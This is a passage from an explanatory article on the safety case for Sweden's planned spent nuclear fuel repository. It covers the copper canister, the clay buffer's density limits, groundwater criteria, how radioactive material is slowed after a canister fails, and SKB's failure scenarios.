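The least reassuring result is a strain of 144 percent at one spot on the inner surface of the copper shell, where the top of the steel insert presses into it in the calculated rock slip. This exceeds the 80 percent limit used in an earlier analysis. However, the strain falls to 16 percent five millimetres into the copper, and the metal at that spot is being compressed, which makes a tear less likely. With a cast iron insert, the corresponding strain is 91 percent, also above the limit. Hedin and colleagues did not analyse creep in the copper separately for the steel version. They argue that the two designs load the shell in much the same way, so SKB's earlier finding for cast iron also holds for steel. Their case for the copper therefore depends on that earlier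 analysis being correct.

The steel insert also has to prevent criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. This could become a concern only if a canister failed, because water would have to get in and slow the neutrons. A chain reaction sustains itself when *k*, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, reaches 1. SKB requires *k* to stay below 0.95 in a water-filled canister that is otherwise intact, and below 0.98 after corrosion has changed the insert.

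The steel insert has a somewhat larger margin than the cast iron insert for fuel from pressurised water reactors, but a smaller one for fuel from boiling water reactors because it leaves more empty space. As the steel corrodes, magnetite, an iron oxide, can fill the space around the fuel and raise *k* to about 0.985. To meet the limit, SKB has to account for fuel becoming less reactive with use, which it did not need to do for boiling water reactor fuel in the cast iron insert.

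The minimum use depends on the fuel's enrichment, the share of uranium-235 in the fresh fuel. At 5 percent enrichment, fuel from a pressurised water reactor must have produced at least 25 megawatt-days of heat per kilogram of uranium, and fuel from a boiling water reactor at least 38. The vast majority of the fuel now in Clab, Sweden's interim store, meets the requirement. SKB must handle the rest case by case, for example by placing an assembly that was used too little among less reactive ones and calculating *k* for that canister.

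## What must the clay and the rock do to protect the canister?

The buffer, the backfill and the rock must keep conditions around the canister within limits it can withstand. The buffer's ability to do this depends almost entirely on the density of its clay.

### Why density matters so much

Bentonite consists mainly of montmorillonite, a mineral made of very thin, stacked sheets. In each sheet, magnesium replaces some of the aluminium and aluminium replaces some of the silicon, which gives the sheet a negative charge. Positive ions such as sodium and calcium sit between the sheets and balance this charge. When the clay gets wet, water moves in around these ions and pushes the sheets apart.

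SKB's *Buffer, backfill and closure process report, PSAR version* (2022), written for the preliminary safety report, illustrates this with rectorite, a mineral in which swelling and non-swelling sheets alternate. In water, the swelling part grows from 1.4 to 1.9 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), while the rest stays the same.

In a deposition hole, the clay soon fills the gaps and cannot expand further, so it presses on the canister and the rock. Denser clay has less room for water between its sheets, so the sheets push harder. It is also stiffer, and its narrower pores make it harder for water to flow through.

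The clay's swelling pressure rises steeply with its density. SKB's example material is MX-80, a Wyoming bentonite that is about 85 percent montmorillonite. In a strong calcium chloride solution, it exerts about 4.8 MPa at a dry density of 1,502 kilograms per cubic metre and 9.8 MPa at 1,577, so 5 percent more clay in the same space roughly doubles the pressure. The clay also swells more strongly in pure water than in salty water.

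SR-Site gives the density of the clay with its pores full of water, while SKB's newer reports mostly use dry density, which leaves the water out. The two are related by

ρ(saturated) = ρ(dry) + ρ(water) · [1 − ρ(dry) / ρ(minerals)]

where the minerals have a density of about 2,780 kilograms per cubic metre and water 1,000. A dry density of 1,500, for example, corresponds to a saturated density of about 1,960. Densities below are for saturated clay unless the text says otherwise.

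### Stopping the flow of water

The buffer's most important function is to limit advection, the transport of dissolved substances by flowing water. SKB uses two indicators for it. One is hydraulic conductivity, which measures how easily water flows through a material, and its criterion is a value below 10⁻¹² metres per second. The flow through the clay is

q = k · i

where *q* is the volume of water that crosses each square metre per second, *k* is the hydraulic conductivity, and *i* is the hydraulic gradient, the drop in water level per metre that drives the flow. With *k* at the limit and a gradient of 1 in 100, the water would advance about 30 centimetres in a million years, if the pores are ignored. With the diffusion figures from the sulphide example in the previous section, diffusion would carry almost 30,000 times as much sulphide through the clay as this flow. Even a gradient a hundred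 times steeper would leave diffusion well ahead, which is why SKB considers the margin large.

The other indicator is swelling pressure, which must exceed 1 MPa. Workers install the buffer as blocks and pellets with gaps between them, and the clay has to swell enough to close the gaps and press tightly against the rock. If the pressure is too low, water can force open a channel (piping). In laboratory samples, piping occurred at about 0.06 MPa, so this margin is also large.

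Both criteria apply to every part of the buffer, because water would take the easiest path through it. They apply only once the clay is saturated, which may take tens to thousands of years, depending on how wet the hole is. Until then, water soaks into the clay but cannot flow through it.

### Keeping microbes inactive

Some bacteria convert sulphate, which is common in groundwater, into sulphide. The buffer contains such bacteria from the start, but they usually lack nutrients. They would have enough only during a period when, for example, materials left behind from construction decompose. Dense clay would then keep their activity low.

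Experiments at SKB's underground laboratory at Äspö, on the Swedish coast, indicated that bacteria in clay with a density of 1,800 kilograms per cubic metre, given unlimited nutrients, would produce enough sulphide to corrode less than 2 micrometres of copper in a thousand years. Even if that rate continued for a million years, the loss would be under 2 millimetres.

In SR-Site, SKB treated density as a useful indicator but set no limit, because the amount of corrosion would also depend on several other factors. By 2022 it required the density to exceed 1,850 kg/m³. A much lower density is enough to keep new microbes from getting in.

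The clay may also contain sulphide in the form of pyrite, a mineral of iron and sulphur. SKB allows sulphide to make up at most 0.5 percent of the buffer's mass. A hole holds about 25 tonnes of dry clay, which could then contain 125 kilograms of sulphide. If all of it reached the copper and corroded it evenly, it would remove about 3 millimetres. The batches of MX-80 that SKB analysed had 0.13 to 0.35 percent pyrite, enough to remove roughly 1 millimetre at most. Pyrite also helps by consuming oxygen trapped during construction. SKB made the pyrite content a design requirement rather than a safety function indicator because nothing adds pyrite to the clay after installation.

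### Holding the canister in place

The 25-tonne canister rests on clay, which can deform slowly under a load. If the canister sank to the bottom of the hole, it would touch the rock or the plate there, and corrosive substances could bypass the buffer. Clay with a higher swelling pressure is stronger and deforms less.

SKB calculated that the canister would sink by less than 2 centimetres at swelling pressures down to 0.1 MPa, and it set the criterion at 0.2 MPa to be cautious. In its models of pressures down to 0.08 MPa, the clay below the canister was still thicker than the clay at its sides. At installation, the clay must be at least 50 centimetres thick above and below the canister and 30 centimetres thick around it.

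The criterion for holding the canister up is much easier to meet than the one for advection. If a buffer lost enough clay for its swelling pressure to fall to 0.5 MPa, it might let water through but would still support the canister.

### Softening a rock slip

When the rock slips across a hole, the clay deforms and spreads the force, so the canister receives only part of it. SR-Site's upper limit on the clay's density, 2,050 kilograms per cubic metre, keeps the clay soft enough to deform this way. In the calculations behind the limit, SKB's engineers assumed that calcium was the main ion in the clay.

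By 2022, SKB had dropped the density limit as the criterion for this function. The buffer must now limit the load from the 5-centimetre slip to what the canister can bear, and the strength test described in the previous section shows which densities of a given clay are acceptable.

### Staying below 100 °C

Heat from the fuel could turn montmorillonite into minerals that swell less, such as illite, so SR-Site's criterion is a buffer temperature below 100 °C. The temperature depends on how much heat the fuel gives off, how far apart the canisters are, and how well the clay and the rock conduct heat. SKB can therefore control it mainly through the layout and by choosing which fuel assemblies go into each canister. The repository stays noticeably warmer than the surrounding rock for about a thousand years.

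Strongly alkaline water also damages the clay. SKB's limit is a pH below 11, which all natural groundwater in Sweden meets. The most likely source of a higher pH is concrete in the repository. In SR-Site, the hole had a concrete plate at the bottom, but the newer design uses copper.

### Limiting the pressure on the canister

SR-Site capped the clay's swelling pressure at 15 MPa. SKB derived this limit by taking the densest clay allowed and assuming water with no dissolved ions, in which the clay swells most. The cap has since been lowered to 10 MPa.

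Ice is another possible source of pressure. Water expands when it freezes, and if that happened inside the buffer, the pressure might damage the canister. The clay resists freezing, however. After the groundwater around it has turned to ice, each further degree of cooling lowers its swelling pressure by about 1.2 MPa, and ice starts to form inside the clay only when the swelling pressure is gone:

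T(freezing) ≈ −p(swelling at 0 °C) / 1.2

with pressure in MPa and temperature in °C. Clay that exerts 6 MPa at 0 °C thus begins to freeze at about −5 °C. Over SR-Site's range of densities, freezing would begin between −4 and −11 °C, so SKB used −4 °C as the criterion. Going slightly below it would not crush a canister at once, because only part of the water freezes at first and the pressure builds up gradually. Experiments also showed that the clay seals as well as before after it has frozen and thawed several times.

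The 2022 report relaxes this limit to −6 °C. By the rule above, clay needs a swelling pressure of at least 7 MPa to avoid freezing at that temperature. But SKB now accepts clay with a swelling pressure as low as 3 MPa at installation, which would begin to freeze at about −2.5 °C in fresh water. The newer limit therefore seems to need further justification, perhaps based on how slowly the pressure rises as ice forms.

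### The density window

Some of these functions need dense clay and others need lighter clay, so the density must stay within a range. SKB's reference range in SR-Site was 1,950 to 2,050 kilograms per cubic metre. The lower end is well above what some functions need. For instance, a density of 1,650 is enough to stop colloids.

SKB no longer specifies one range of dry density for all clays. It has left the choice of bentonite open because deposits differ and the repository will need clay for decades. SKB must test each clay it uses to find the dry densities that give a swelling pressure between 3 and 10 MPa, a hydraulic conductivity below 10⁻¹² metres per second and an acceptable strength. The 3 MPa minimum applies once the installed clay is saturated, and allows the clay to lose some density before its swelling pressure falls to the long-term minimum of 1 MPa.

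For MX-80, the window based on swelling pressure is a dry density of 1,453 to 1,558 kilograms per cubic metre. Salty water, in which the clay swells least, sets the lower limit, and pure water sets the upper one. The window corresponds to a saturated density of about 1,930 to 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre. That is about two-thirds as wide as the range in SR-Site, and the upper end is about 50 kilograms per cubic metre lower.

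Staying within this range everywhere in a hole is difficult, because the buffer consists of solid blocks above and below the canister but rings around it, with a gap that workers fill with lighter pellets. SKB simulated 10,000 holes with MX-80 and the expected variation in blocks, pellets and hole dimensions. The calculated swelling pressure was 4.8 to 7.5 MPa around the canister and 9.8 to 12.7 MPa in the blocks. SKB accepts the higher values, and the average for a whole hole stays just below 10 MPa. It evidently applies the upper limit less strictly than the lower ones, which every part of the buffer has to meet.

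### The backfill holds the buffer down

Rock encloses the buffer at the sides and below, but only the tunnel backfill lies above it. As the buffer swells, it pushes upwards and compresses the backfill until the two are in balance. If the backfill compressed too easily, the buffer would expand too far and become less dense.

The backfill's only containment function is to counteract the buffer's upward expansion. High backfill density helps, but SKB sets no criterion for it because the outcome also depends on friction, the stiffness of both clays and which of them gets wet first. Instead, SKB checks whether the buffer still meets its own criteria after expanding. SKB calculates that the newer design would meet the requirements even if the buffer rose by 17.5 centimetres.

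At installation, the backfill must be dense enough to give a swelling pressure of more than 1 MPa. For Asha 2012, the clay SKB uses as an example, the limit is a dry density of 1,361 kilograms per cubic metre. Blasting always removes more rock than planned, and the light pellets that fill the extra space lower the average density. SKB calculates that the density would stay above the limit, at 1,488 with the expected excess of 18 percent and 1,437 with 30 percent, the most it would accept.

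### What the groundwater must be like

SKB gives the rock four containment functions: providing favourable chemistry, water flow, mechanical conditions and temperature. Most of the limits on these conditions come from what the canister and the clay can tolerate, so they concern the rock only indirectly.

The groundwater must contain no dissolved oxygen, which could corrode the copper directly. Oxygen reacts quickly with dissolved iron and sulphide, so finding either in the water shows that the oxygen has gone, and SKB does not need a numerical limit. Sulphate and nitrate could in principle act as oxidants too, but only with the help of microbes.

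The groundwater also needs some salt. Positive ions help to hold the clay sheets together at the surface of the buffer, where it meets water in a fracture. In very dilute water, the sheets can come apart and drift away as colloids. The criterion in SR-Site is

[Na⁺] + [K⁺] + 2[Ca²⁺] + 2[Mg²⁺] + … > 4 millimoles per litre

so that each ion counts according to its charge. Four millimoles of sodium per litre would be just enough, as would two of calcium. In table salt, that is about a quarter of a gram per litre, less than a hundredth of the concentration in the ocean.

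SKB set the limit on total positive charge because the clay exchanges ions with the water. As calcium enters the clay and sodium leaves it, the calcium concentration at the clay's surface may drop, but the total positive charge in the water stays the same because the water has to remain electrically neutral. One limit therefore covers many mixtures of ions.

In the 2022 report the limit is 8 millimoles per litre, twice the 2011 limit. SKB had considerably revised its account of how clay washes away, and water that met the 2011 limit might not meet the new one.

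Too much salt is also harmful because it weakens the clay's swelling. SKB gives rough upper limits of 35 grams of sodium chloride per litre for the backfill, which is about as salty as the ocean, and 100 grams per litre for the denser buffer. It does not use these limits as criteria because they depend strongly on the clay.

Very high chloride concentrations can also help corrode copper if the water is acidic. To rule this out, SKB requires a pH above 4 and less than 2 moles of chloride per litre, a limit more than three times the concentration in the ocean. These limits leave no margin before such corrosion could begin, but the groundwater at Forsmark should never come close to them. Rising salinity would also impair the backfill long before it affected the copper.

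SKB says only that concentrations of the other harmful substances should be low. These include sulphide, as well as hydrogen, methane and organic carbon, which bacteria could use to make more sulphide. They also include potassium and iron, which could alter the clay. As long as the buffer is intact, sulphide would be a problem only at concentrations considerably higher than any observed in Swedish groundwater.

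### How the rock limits the supply

The amount of sulphide that reaches a canister depends on how much water passes the hole as well as on what the water contains. SKB describes this with the equivalent flow rate, *Q*. It is the volume of groundwater per year that would have to give up all its sulphide to supply the amount that actually passes from the fracture into the clay. The supply over a time *t* is then

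N = Q · c · t

where *c* is the concentration in the groundwater. As a rule of thumb, SKB considers a *Q* below 10⁻⁴ cubic metres per year, a tenth of a litre, favourable. With the concentration from the earlier corrosion example, 0.01 moles per cubic metre, one mole of sulphide would reach the buffer in a million years. In the earlier example, which assumed fresh sulphide all around the clay, about 90 moles reached every square metre of copper, or well over a thousand for the whole canister. If the rock is good, most of the protection against sulphide may come from the lack of water to carry it.

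*Q* is low if little water flows in the fractures that cross the hole and those fractures touch the clay over a small area. The clay must also be intact and tight against the wall of the hole, so that sulphide can leave the fractures only by diffusion. Heat can raise *Q* by making flakes of rock break off the wall, which gives the water a larger area of contact with the clay.

SKB's other indicator for water flow is transport resistance, the area of fracture surface along a path divided by the flow of water through it, measured in years per metre. A high resistance gives the rock more opportunity to react with water flowing down from the surface, for example by removing oxygen. Neither this indicator nor *Q* has a criterion.

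### Stable and warm enough rock

The rock's mechanical function is to limit both the groundwater pressure and the slip across deposition holes. The limits on slip come from the analysis of the canister. SKB has to estimate the likely movement of the rock at Forsmark separately, from the size of the fractures, their distance from large faults and the earthquakes that might follow an ice age.

SR-Site sets two lower limits on the temperature of the rock at repository depth. The rock must stay above −4 °C to keep the buffer from freezing. If the rock slips, it must be above 0 °C, because SKB's calculations of the canister's strength cover only temperatures down to 0 °C. The canister might well survive a slip at −1 °C, but those calculations can't be used to show it.

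Freezing of the groundwater itself is usually harmless. SKB expects groundwater to freeze to a depth of 100 to 200 metres in cold periods. At 450 metres, the pressure lowers the freezing point of pure water to −0.3 °C. Freezing would become a concern if the buffer had already lost so much clay that a water-filled hole had formed next to the canister, because ice forming there could press on the copper.

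### How the functions depend on one another

The rock slows any release, and it also protects the canister both directly and by preserving the buffer. The backfill helps protect the canister by holding the buffer in place.

The longest chain of safety functions protects the canister from corrosion. Salt in the groundwater keeps the clay from eroding, and the backfill keeps the clay compressed. Dense clay has a high swelling pressure and a low hydraulic conductivity, so sulphide can reach the copper only by diffusion. Low groundwater flow in the rock limits how much sulphide reaches the clay. If the groundwater becomes too dilute, the clay may erode enough for flowing water to carry sulphide to the copper, but the rock still limits the supply in most deposition holes.

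The clay and the rock each limit part of the isostatic pressure on the canister. To protect it against shear load, any slip in the rock must be small and slow enough, and at the same time the clay must be soft enough and the temperature above 0 °C.

The functions are therefore far from independent, and counting them as separate layers of protection would overestimate the safety of the repository. When clay washes away, the buffer loses density, which can impair several functions at once. The buffer first becomes less able to suppress microbes and prevent advection, and may eventually no longer hold up the canister. Less dense clay is also softer, though, so the canister in that hole would be somewhat safer if the rock slipped. Dilute water also has opposing effects, because it gives the clay its highest swelling pressure but is the water most likely to wash the clay away.

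SKB acknowledges that its newer list of buffer criteria is not fully consistent. Some criteria describe the clay, while others, such as the groundwater's charge, describe surroundings that the clay barely affects. SR-Site listed the charge under the rock. The 2022 report lists it under the buffer's function of retaining enough mass, although the value still has to be checked in the groundwater.

The table gives the containment criteria from both reports. The margins apply to the SR-Site criteria, and a dash in the fourth column means the 2022 report does not include the item among its buffer criteria.

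| Function | Indicator | SR-Site criterion (2011) | 2022 report | Margin in SR-Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buffer** | | | | |
| Limit advection | Hydraulic conductivity | < 10⁻¹² m/s | Same | Wide |
| Limit advection | Swelling pressure | > 1 MPa | Same | Wide, as channels formed at about 0.06 MPa |
| Reduce microbial activity | Density | High | > 1,850 kg/m³ | No limit set |
| Soften rock shear | Density | < 2,050 kg/m³ | Acceptable load on the canister in a 5 cm slip at 1 m/s | None in the worst case |
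| Resist transformation | Temperature | < 100 °C | Same | Wide |
| Prevent the canister from sinking | Swelling pressure | > 0.2 MPa | Same | Wide, as 0.08 MPa is still acceptable |
| Limit pressure on the canister | Swelling pressure | < 15 MPa | < 10 MPa | Possibly wide, given the canister's strength |
| Limit pressure on the canister | Buffer temperature | > −4 °C | > −6 °C | Narrow for the lightest clay, at least 2 °C for normal clay |
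| **Backfill** | | | | |
| Counteract buffer expansion | Density | High | – | No limit set |
| **Rock** | | | | |
| Favourable chemistry | Dissolved oxygen | None | – | No numerical limit |
| Favourable chemistry | Total positive charge | > 4 mmol/l | > 8 mmol/l | Narrow, a factor of two in experiments |
| Favourable chemistry | pH | < 11 | Same | Not quantified, a practical limit |
| Favourable chemistry | pH and chloride | pH > 4 and chloride < 2 mol/l | – | None to the onset of corrosion, wide to expected groundwater |
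| Favourable chemistry | Salinity, sulphide, nutrients, potassium, iron | Limited | – | No limit set |
| Favourable water flow | Transport resistance | High (rule of thumb: > 10,000 years/m) | – | No limit set |
| Favourable water flow | Equivalent flow rate | Low (rule of thumb: < 10⁻⁴ m³/year) | – | No limit set |
| Mechanical stability | Groundwater pressure | Limited | – | No separate limit |
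| Mechanical stability | Slip across the hole | < 5 cm, < 1 m/s | Same values, in the buffer's shear function | None in the worst case |
| Favourable temperature | Rock temperature, for freezing | > −4 °C | > −6 °C, for the buffer | Same as for the buffer |
| Favourable temperature | Rock temperature, during a slip | > 0 °C | – | Not quantified, the lowest temperature in the calculations |

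## What slows the release if a canister fails?

Once a canister has a hole in it, the fuel, the damaged canister, the clay and the rock can still slow the release, but they slow some substances far more than others. Plutonium-239 will probably decay underground because it dissolves poorly, sticks to minerals and has a half-life of 24,000 years. Iodine-129 dissolves easily, sticks to almost nothing and has a half-life of 16 million years, so any that gets out of the fuel will probably reach the surface.

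### Out of the fuel

When water reaches the fuel, a small share of the radioactive atoms dissolves almost at once because they have collected in gaps and cracks. Others are in the metal parts of the fuel assemblies and come out as the metal corrodes, which SKB pessimistically assumes takes 1,000 years on average. Most are inside the uranium dioxide and can't leave until it dissolves, which SKB estimates takes about 10 million years. At that rate, a canister with two tonnes of fuel would lose roughly 0.2 grams of it a year.

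The indicators for this function are the fuel's dissolution rate and the metal's corrosion rate, and neither has a criterion. The fuel dissolves more slowly in water without oxygen, so the function depends on groundwater chemistry.

The dose from a failed canister depends strongly on how fast the fuel dissolves. A few canisters contain damaged fuel that has oxidised and dissolves about 2,900 times faster than normal. SKB considered a canister with only 0.7 percent of its contents in this form. If it failed, it would give about 20 times the dose of an ordinary failed canister for some 3,000 years. But there is so little of this fuel that it adds almost nothing to the total risk.

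Many elements, including plutonium, also have a low solubility. Once the water in the canister has dissolved as much of an element as it can, the rest forms new solids. SKB calls this function precipitation and uses the solubility of each element as the indicator, again without a criterion. The fuel and the canister must also prevent a chain reaction, and for this SR-Site does set a criterion, which is that the *k* described earlier must stay below 0.95.

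### Through the damaged canister

A damaged canister can still hold back water and radioactive material. SKB's two indicators for this are the time it takes for water to form a continuous path between the fuel and the outside, and the time until the hole is so large that the canister no longer slows the water or radioactive material. SKB sets no criterion for either, since the times depend on the type of damage and the canister was not designed to hold material back after it is damaged.

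For a pinhole, SKB assumes that the water path takes 1,000 years to form and that the hole suddenly becomes large 9,000 years later. For a canister that starts with a large opening, it assumes that the path takes 100 years to form and that the opening offers no resistance to the release after that.

Water that enters a failed canister also corrodes the iron insert and produces hydrogen. The buffer must let this gas escape before its pressure does any damage. A low swelling pressure in the buffer helps, but SKB could not say how low it should be.

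### Through the clay

Dissolved atoms cross an intact buffer by diffusion. Many also sorb, which means that they attach to the surface of the clay for a while before moving on. The sorption coefficient, *K*, is the amount attached to each kilogram of clay divided by the concentration in the water. A typical crossing time is

t ≈ L² · (ε + ρK) / (2D)

where *L* is the thickness of the clay, *D* is the diffusivity, *ε* is the share of the clay's volume that is water, and *ρ* is its dry density.

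An atom that does not sorb takes about nine years to diffuse through 35 centimetres of clay containing 45 percent water, if the diffusivity is the same as in the earlier sulphide example. A strongly sorbing atom takes about 290,000 years if the clay's dry density is 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre and *K* is 10 cubic metres per kilogram. Most plutonium-239 would decay in that time, but almost no iodine-129 would decay in nine years. The indicators are *K* and *D*, and SKB sets no criterion for either.

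Sorption and low solubility would slow the release less if colloids from the fuel could pass through the buffer, so SR-Site requires a buffer density above 1,650 kilograms per cubic metre to stop them. If the buffer is missing, SKB does not rely on low solubility in its calculations, because the colloids could then escape.

An atom that leaves the buffer can enter the backfill, the damaged rock under the tunnel floor, or a fracture that crosses the deposition hole. SR-Site requires the backfill to have a hydraulic conductivity below 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second, a swelling pressure above 0.1 MPa and a temperature above −2 °C. The conductivity limit is 100 times higher than the buffer's because the backfill only has to avoid becoming a shortcut, not ensure that transport is mainly by diffusion.

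SKB calculated what would happen if the backfill lost its swelling pressure and a gap opened along the tunnel ceiling. The peak dose from a canister with a pinhole rose from 0.65 to 2.7 microsieverts a year. The Swedish limit corresponds to 14 microsieverts a year. The backfill can also sorb radioactive material, but this function has no criterion.

### Along the fractures

The rock beside a fracture has microscopic pores filled with still water. Atoms diffuse from the fracture into these pores, which specialists call matrix diffusion, and may sorb to the pore walls before diffusing back. The more rock surface a given amount of water meets, the more time the atoms spend in the pores. The transport resistance, *F*, measures this:

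F = A₁/q₁ + A₂/q₂ + …

where each *A* is the area of both walls of one fracture along the path, and each *q* is the volume of water that flows through it per year.

If water follows a fracture for 100 metres in a strip one metre wide, the two walls have a combined area of 200 square metres. If 20 litres flow through each year, *F* is 10,000 years per metre, which is SKB's rule of thumb for favourable rock. *F* is different from the water's travel time, which would be six months if the walls were 0.1 millimetres apart.

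For a steady release, the share of a substance that gets through before decaying is approximately

S = exp(−F · √(λ · D · (ε + ρK)))

where *λ* is the fraction that decays per year and the other symbols now describe the rock. This ignores decay in the flowing water and assumes that the pores extend far into the rock. The table uses round figures: a diffusivity of 10⁻¹⁴ square metres per second, pores that fill 0.2 percent of the rock, and a rock density of 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre. *K* is 0.01 cubic metres per kilogram for plutonium and zero for iodine.

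| Transport resistance (years per metre) | Plutonium-239 that gets through | Iodine-129 that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 21% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 6 million | 99.5% |

The path through the rock greatly affects the release of a strongly sorbing nuclide (a particular kind of atom, such as plutonium-239), but even excellent rock makes almost no difference for iodine.

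In SKB's main calculation of corrosion failures, the rock reduces the dose by a factor of only about three. The canisters most likely to corrode through are in holes with high water flow, and SKB notes that the paths leading away from them also tend to have low transport resistance. The average transport resistance for the whole repository would therefore overstate the resistance along these paths.

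Colloids in the fractures could carry sorbing nuclides past the pores, so SKB wants a low colloid concentration but sets no limit on it. It tested the effect by assuming that plutonium and similar elements attach permanently to colloids and that the rock does not slow the colloids. The total dose hardly changed, because it came mainly from iodine-129, carbon-14 and radium-226, whose transport does not depend on colloids.

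### Why few of these functions have criteria

Six of the 11 criteria for retardation in SR-Site also apply to containment. Two of the six are limits on the buffer's swelling pressure, and the other four concern the buffer's hydraulic conductivity and temperature and the groundwater's positive charge and pH. The table gives the remaining five criteria and the main indicators that have no criterion. Two of these indicators, transport resistance and equivalent flow rate, also apply to containment.

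| Part | Function | Indicator | SR-Site criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Contain radioactive material | Dissolution rate of the fuel, corrosion rate of the metal | None |
| Fuel | Precipitation | Solubility of each element | None |
| Fuel | Avoid a chain reaction | *k* | < 0.95 |
| Canister | Provide transport resistance | Time until release starts, time until the hole is large | None |
| Canister | Avoid a chain reaction | Geometry and materials | None |
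| Buffer | Filter colloids | Density | > 1,650 kg/m³ |
| Buffer | Sorb radioactive material | Sorption coefficient, diffusivity | None |
| Buffer | Let gas escape | Swelling pressure | None |
| Backfill | Limit advection | Hydraulic conductivity | < 10⁻¹⁰ m/s |
| Backfill | Limit advection | Swelling pressure | > 0.1 MPa |
| Backfill | Limit advection | Temperature | > −2 °C |
| Backfill | Sorb radioactive material | Sorption coefficient | None |
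| Rock | Favourable flow and transport | Transport resistance, equivalent flow rate | None (rules of thumb only) |
| Rock | Favourable flow and transport | Sorption coefficient, diffusivity, colloid concentration | None |

SKB uses a criterion mainly to decide whether it can ignore a process. For most retardation functions, SKB instead needs to know how much they slow the release, and it can use that value directly in the dose calculation.

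*A guide to the radionuclide transport calculations in the SR-Site and PSAR* (Lindgren and Marsic, 2025) documents the many inputs to the calculation so that others can reproduce the results. PSAR is SKB's newer assessment. The inputs include the share of each nuclide that dissolves at once, how fast the fuel dissolves, solubilities, the flow of water at each hole, the transport resistance of each path, and sorption and diffusion in the clay and the rock.

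As with sulphide in the groundwater, a single limit on how fast the fuel dissolves would not suit every deposition hole. Fuel that dissolves ten times faster may be acceptable in a hole without a water-carrying fracture, but not in one from which water flows quickly to the surface.

An indicator can be important even if it has no criterion. According to SKB, most of the uncertainty in the dose comes from the fuel's dissolution rate, the canister's failure time and the rock's transport resistance.

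### What happens when SKB removes a barrier

To see how much each barrier contributes, SKB repeated the calculation with parts of the repository missing from all 6,000 holes. The opening section gave some early results. The full set is in SKB's 2022 transport report and is mostly unchanged since SR-Site.

| What SKB removes | Calculated dose |
|---|---|
| Half a metre of buffer, leaving a gap beside each canister | At least ten times below the limit. The first canisters fail after nearly 50,000 years |
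| The canisters' tightness, by giving each a pinhole that later grows | Similar to the next case after 10,000 years |
| The canisters' containment, by giving each a large opening | Never above natural background. Less than ten times the limit after 10,000 years |
| The same, plus half a metre of buffer | Comparable to background for 10,000 years, then close to the case with the buffer |
| The same, plus all retention in the rock | Around 100 millisieverts a year in the first 1,000 years, about 100 times background |
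| The canisters' containment and the slow dissolution of fuel and metal | Still above background after 10,000 years |

The fuel slows the release by dissolving slowly. If it dissolved within 100 years, as in the last case, the dose would be considerably higher for more than 100,000 years.

In SR-Site, the calculated dose with large openings in the canisters and part of the buffer missing peaked at about three times background, largely because of silver-108m from the reactors' control rods. SKB had assumed that all the silver escapes at once, but new corrosion data reduced the share that does so to 0.03 percent. With this lower estimate, the buffer seems to do much less to limit the peak dose, even though the clay itself has not changed.

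In 2022 SKB added less extreme cases, in which every canister has failed from the start but still offers some resistance. It assumed that water takes 1,000 years to form a path in each canister, that a tenth of the canisters have lost their remaining resistance by then, and that the rest lose it 10,000 years after the initial failure.

| Assumption about the rest of the repository | Peak dose (microsieverts a year) | Time of peak (years) |
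|---|---|---|
| Buffer intact | 33 | About 15,000 |
| Buffer gradually washes away | 33 | About 15,000 |
| Buffer gone from every hole after 20,000 years | 66 | About 55,000 |
| Buffer intact, but all canisters lose their resistance as soon as water forms a path | 216 | About 2,500 |

Two other fracture models gave peaks of 43 and 53 microsieverts. SKB concludes that in the first two cases, about half of the canisters could fail at the start without exceeding the limit. Simple proportion gives 43 percent.

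In these cases, the resistance of the damaged canisters reduces the peak dose more than the buffer does, although SKB did not design them to do this. Carbon-14, which people would receive mainly from eating fish, causes the highest peak. Its half-life is 5,730 years, so a delay of 10,000 years would let most of it decay, but almost none of the iodine-129.

Ranking the barriers by these numbers would be a mistake, because every case with failed canisters leaves out the buffer's most important function, protecting the copper. The total dose also doesn't show the buffer's effect on nuclides that contribute little to it. For example, the buffer stops much of the plutonium, but if the buffer is missing, the rock can stop it instead. The effect of losing the buffer becomes obvious only when SKB's calculation also leaves out retention in the rock.

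Even then, SKB leaves out only part of the rock's effect. It still assumes that little water flows at repository depth, that only about a sixth of the holes connect to water-carrying fractures, and that the groundwater chemistry is favourable. Another calculation better shows how much these conditions matter. If SKB used every planned hole, including those with high water flow or large fractures, the peak dose from corrosion would be 12 microsieverts a year, compared with about 0.2 in its main calculation. Rejecting the worst holes therefore reduces the dose by a factor of roughly 60, compared with a factor of three for retention in the rock.

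## What happens when a criterion is not met?

When the repository does not meet a criterion, SKB works out how that could happen, how likely it is and what dose would result. It starts with the reference evolution, which describes how the repository can reasonably be expected to develop. For this evolution, SR-Site assumes that every part is built as specified, within the allowed tolerances, and that the climate then repeats the last glacial cycle eight times, with each cycle lasting about 120,000 years. A variant starts with a longer warm period caused by greenhouse gases.

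SKB assesses the safety functions for the first temperate period after closure, at the end of the first glacial cycle, and after a million years. Most hold throughout. The main exception is the buffer, which SKB expects to work as intended only until dilute groundwater reaches it.

### Starting from a failed repository

The reference evolution is one plausible future among many. To find the others that matter, SKB lists the ways a repository can be in a failed state, meaning that at least one part no longer fulfils its function. SKB turns these states into scenarios without considering how likely they are, then looks for every conceivable way each could arise.

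SKB derives three scenarios from the canister's three containment functions: failure by corrosion, by isostatic load and by shear load. The buffer can fail in five ways: the clay could let water flow through it, freeze, turn into other minerals, be too dense, or harbour active microbes. SKB made separate scenarios for the first three, which it calls advection, freezing and transformation. The canister scenarios cover excess density and microbes, because both depend on the density of the clay. The rock has no scenarios of its own. SKB treats groundwater changes and rock movements as possible causes of the other failures.

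If a criterion held in the reference evolution, SKB looks for conditions that would violate it. If it did not hold, or if the indicator has no criterion, SKB examines how much worse the value could get. For buffer advection, for example, SKB asks whether workers could install too little clay, whether clay could wash away faster than the model predicts, and whether the water could be more dilute or flow faster than in the reference evolution.

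SKB then labels each scenario "less probable" or "residual". A less probable scenario might occur, so SKB estimates its likelihood and adds its consequences to the risk. SKB leaves residual scenarios out of the risk. To label a scenario residual, SKB has to argue that it is not physically reasonable, given a cautious reading of what scientists know about the barriers and the climate, rather than show that its probability is below a set threshold.

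SKB analyses the buffer scenarios first and carries forward only those it cannot rule out. The canister scenarios then start from either an intact buffer or one of these failed buffer states, which covers most combinations of buffer and canister scenarios.

### The scenarios that SKB set aside

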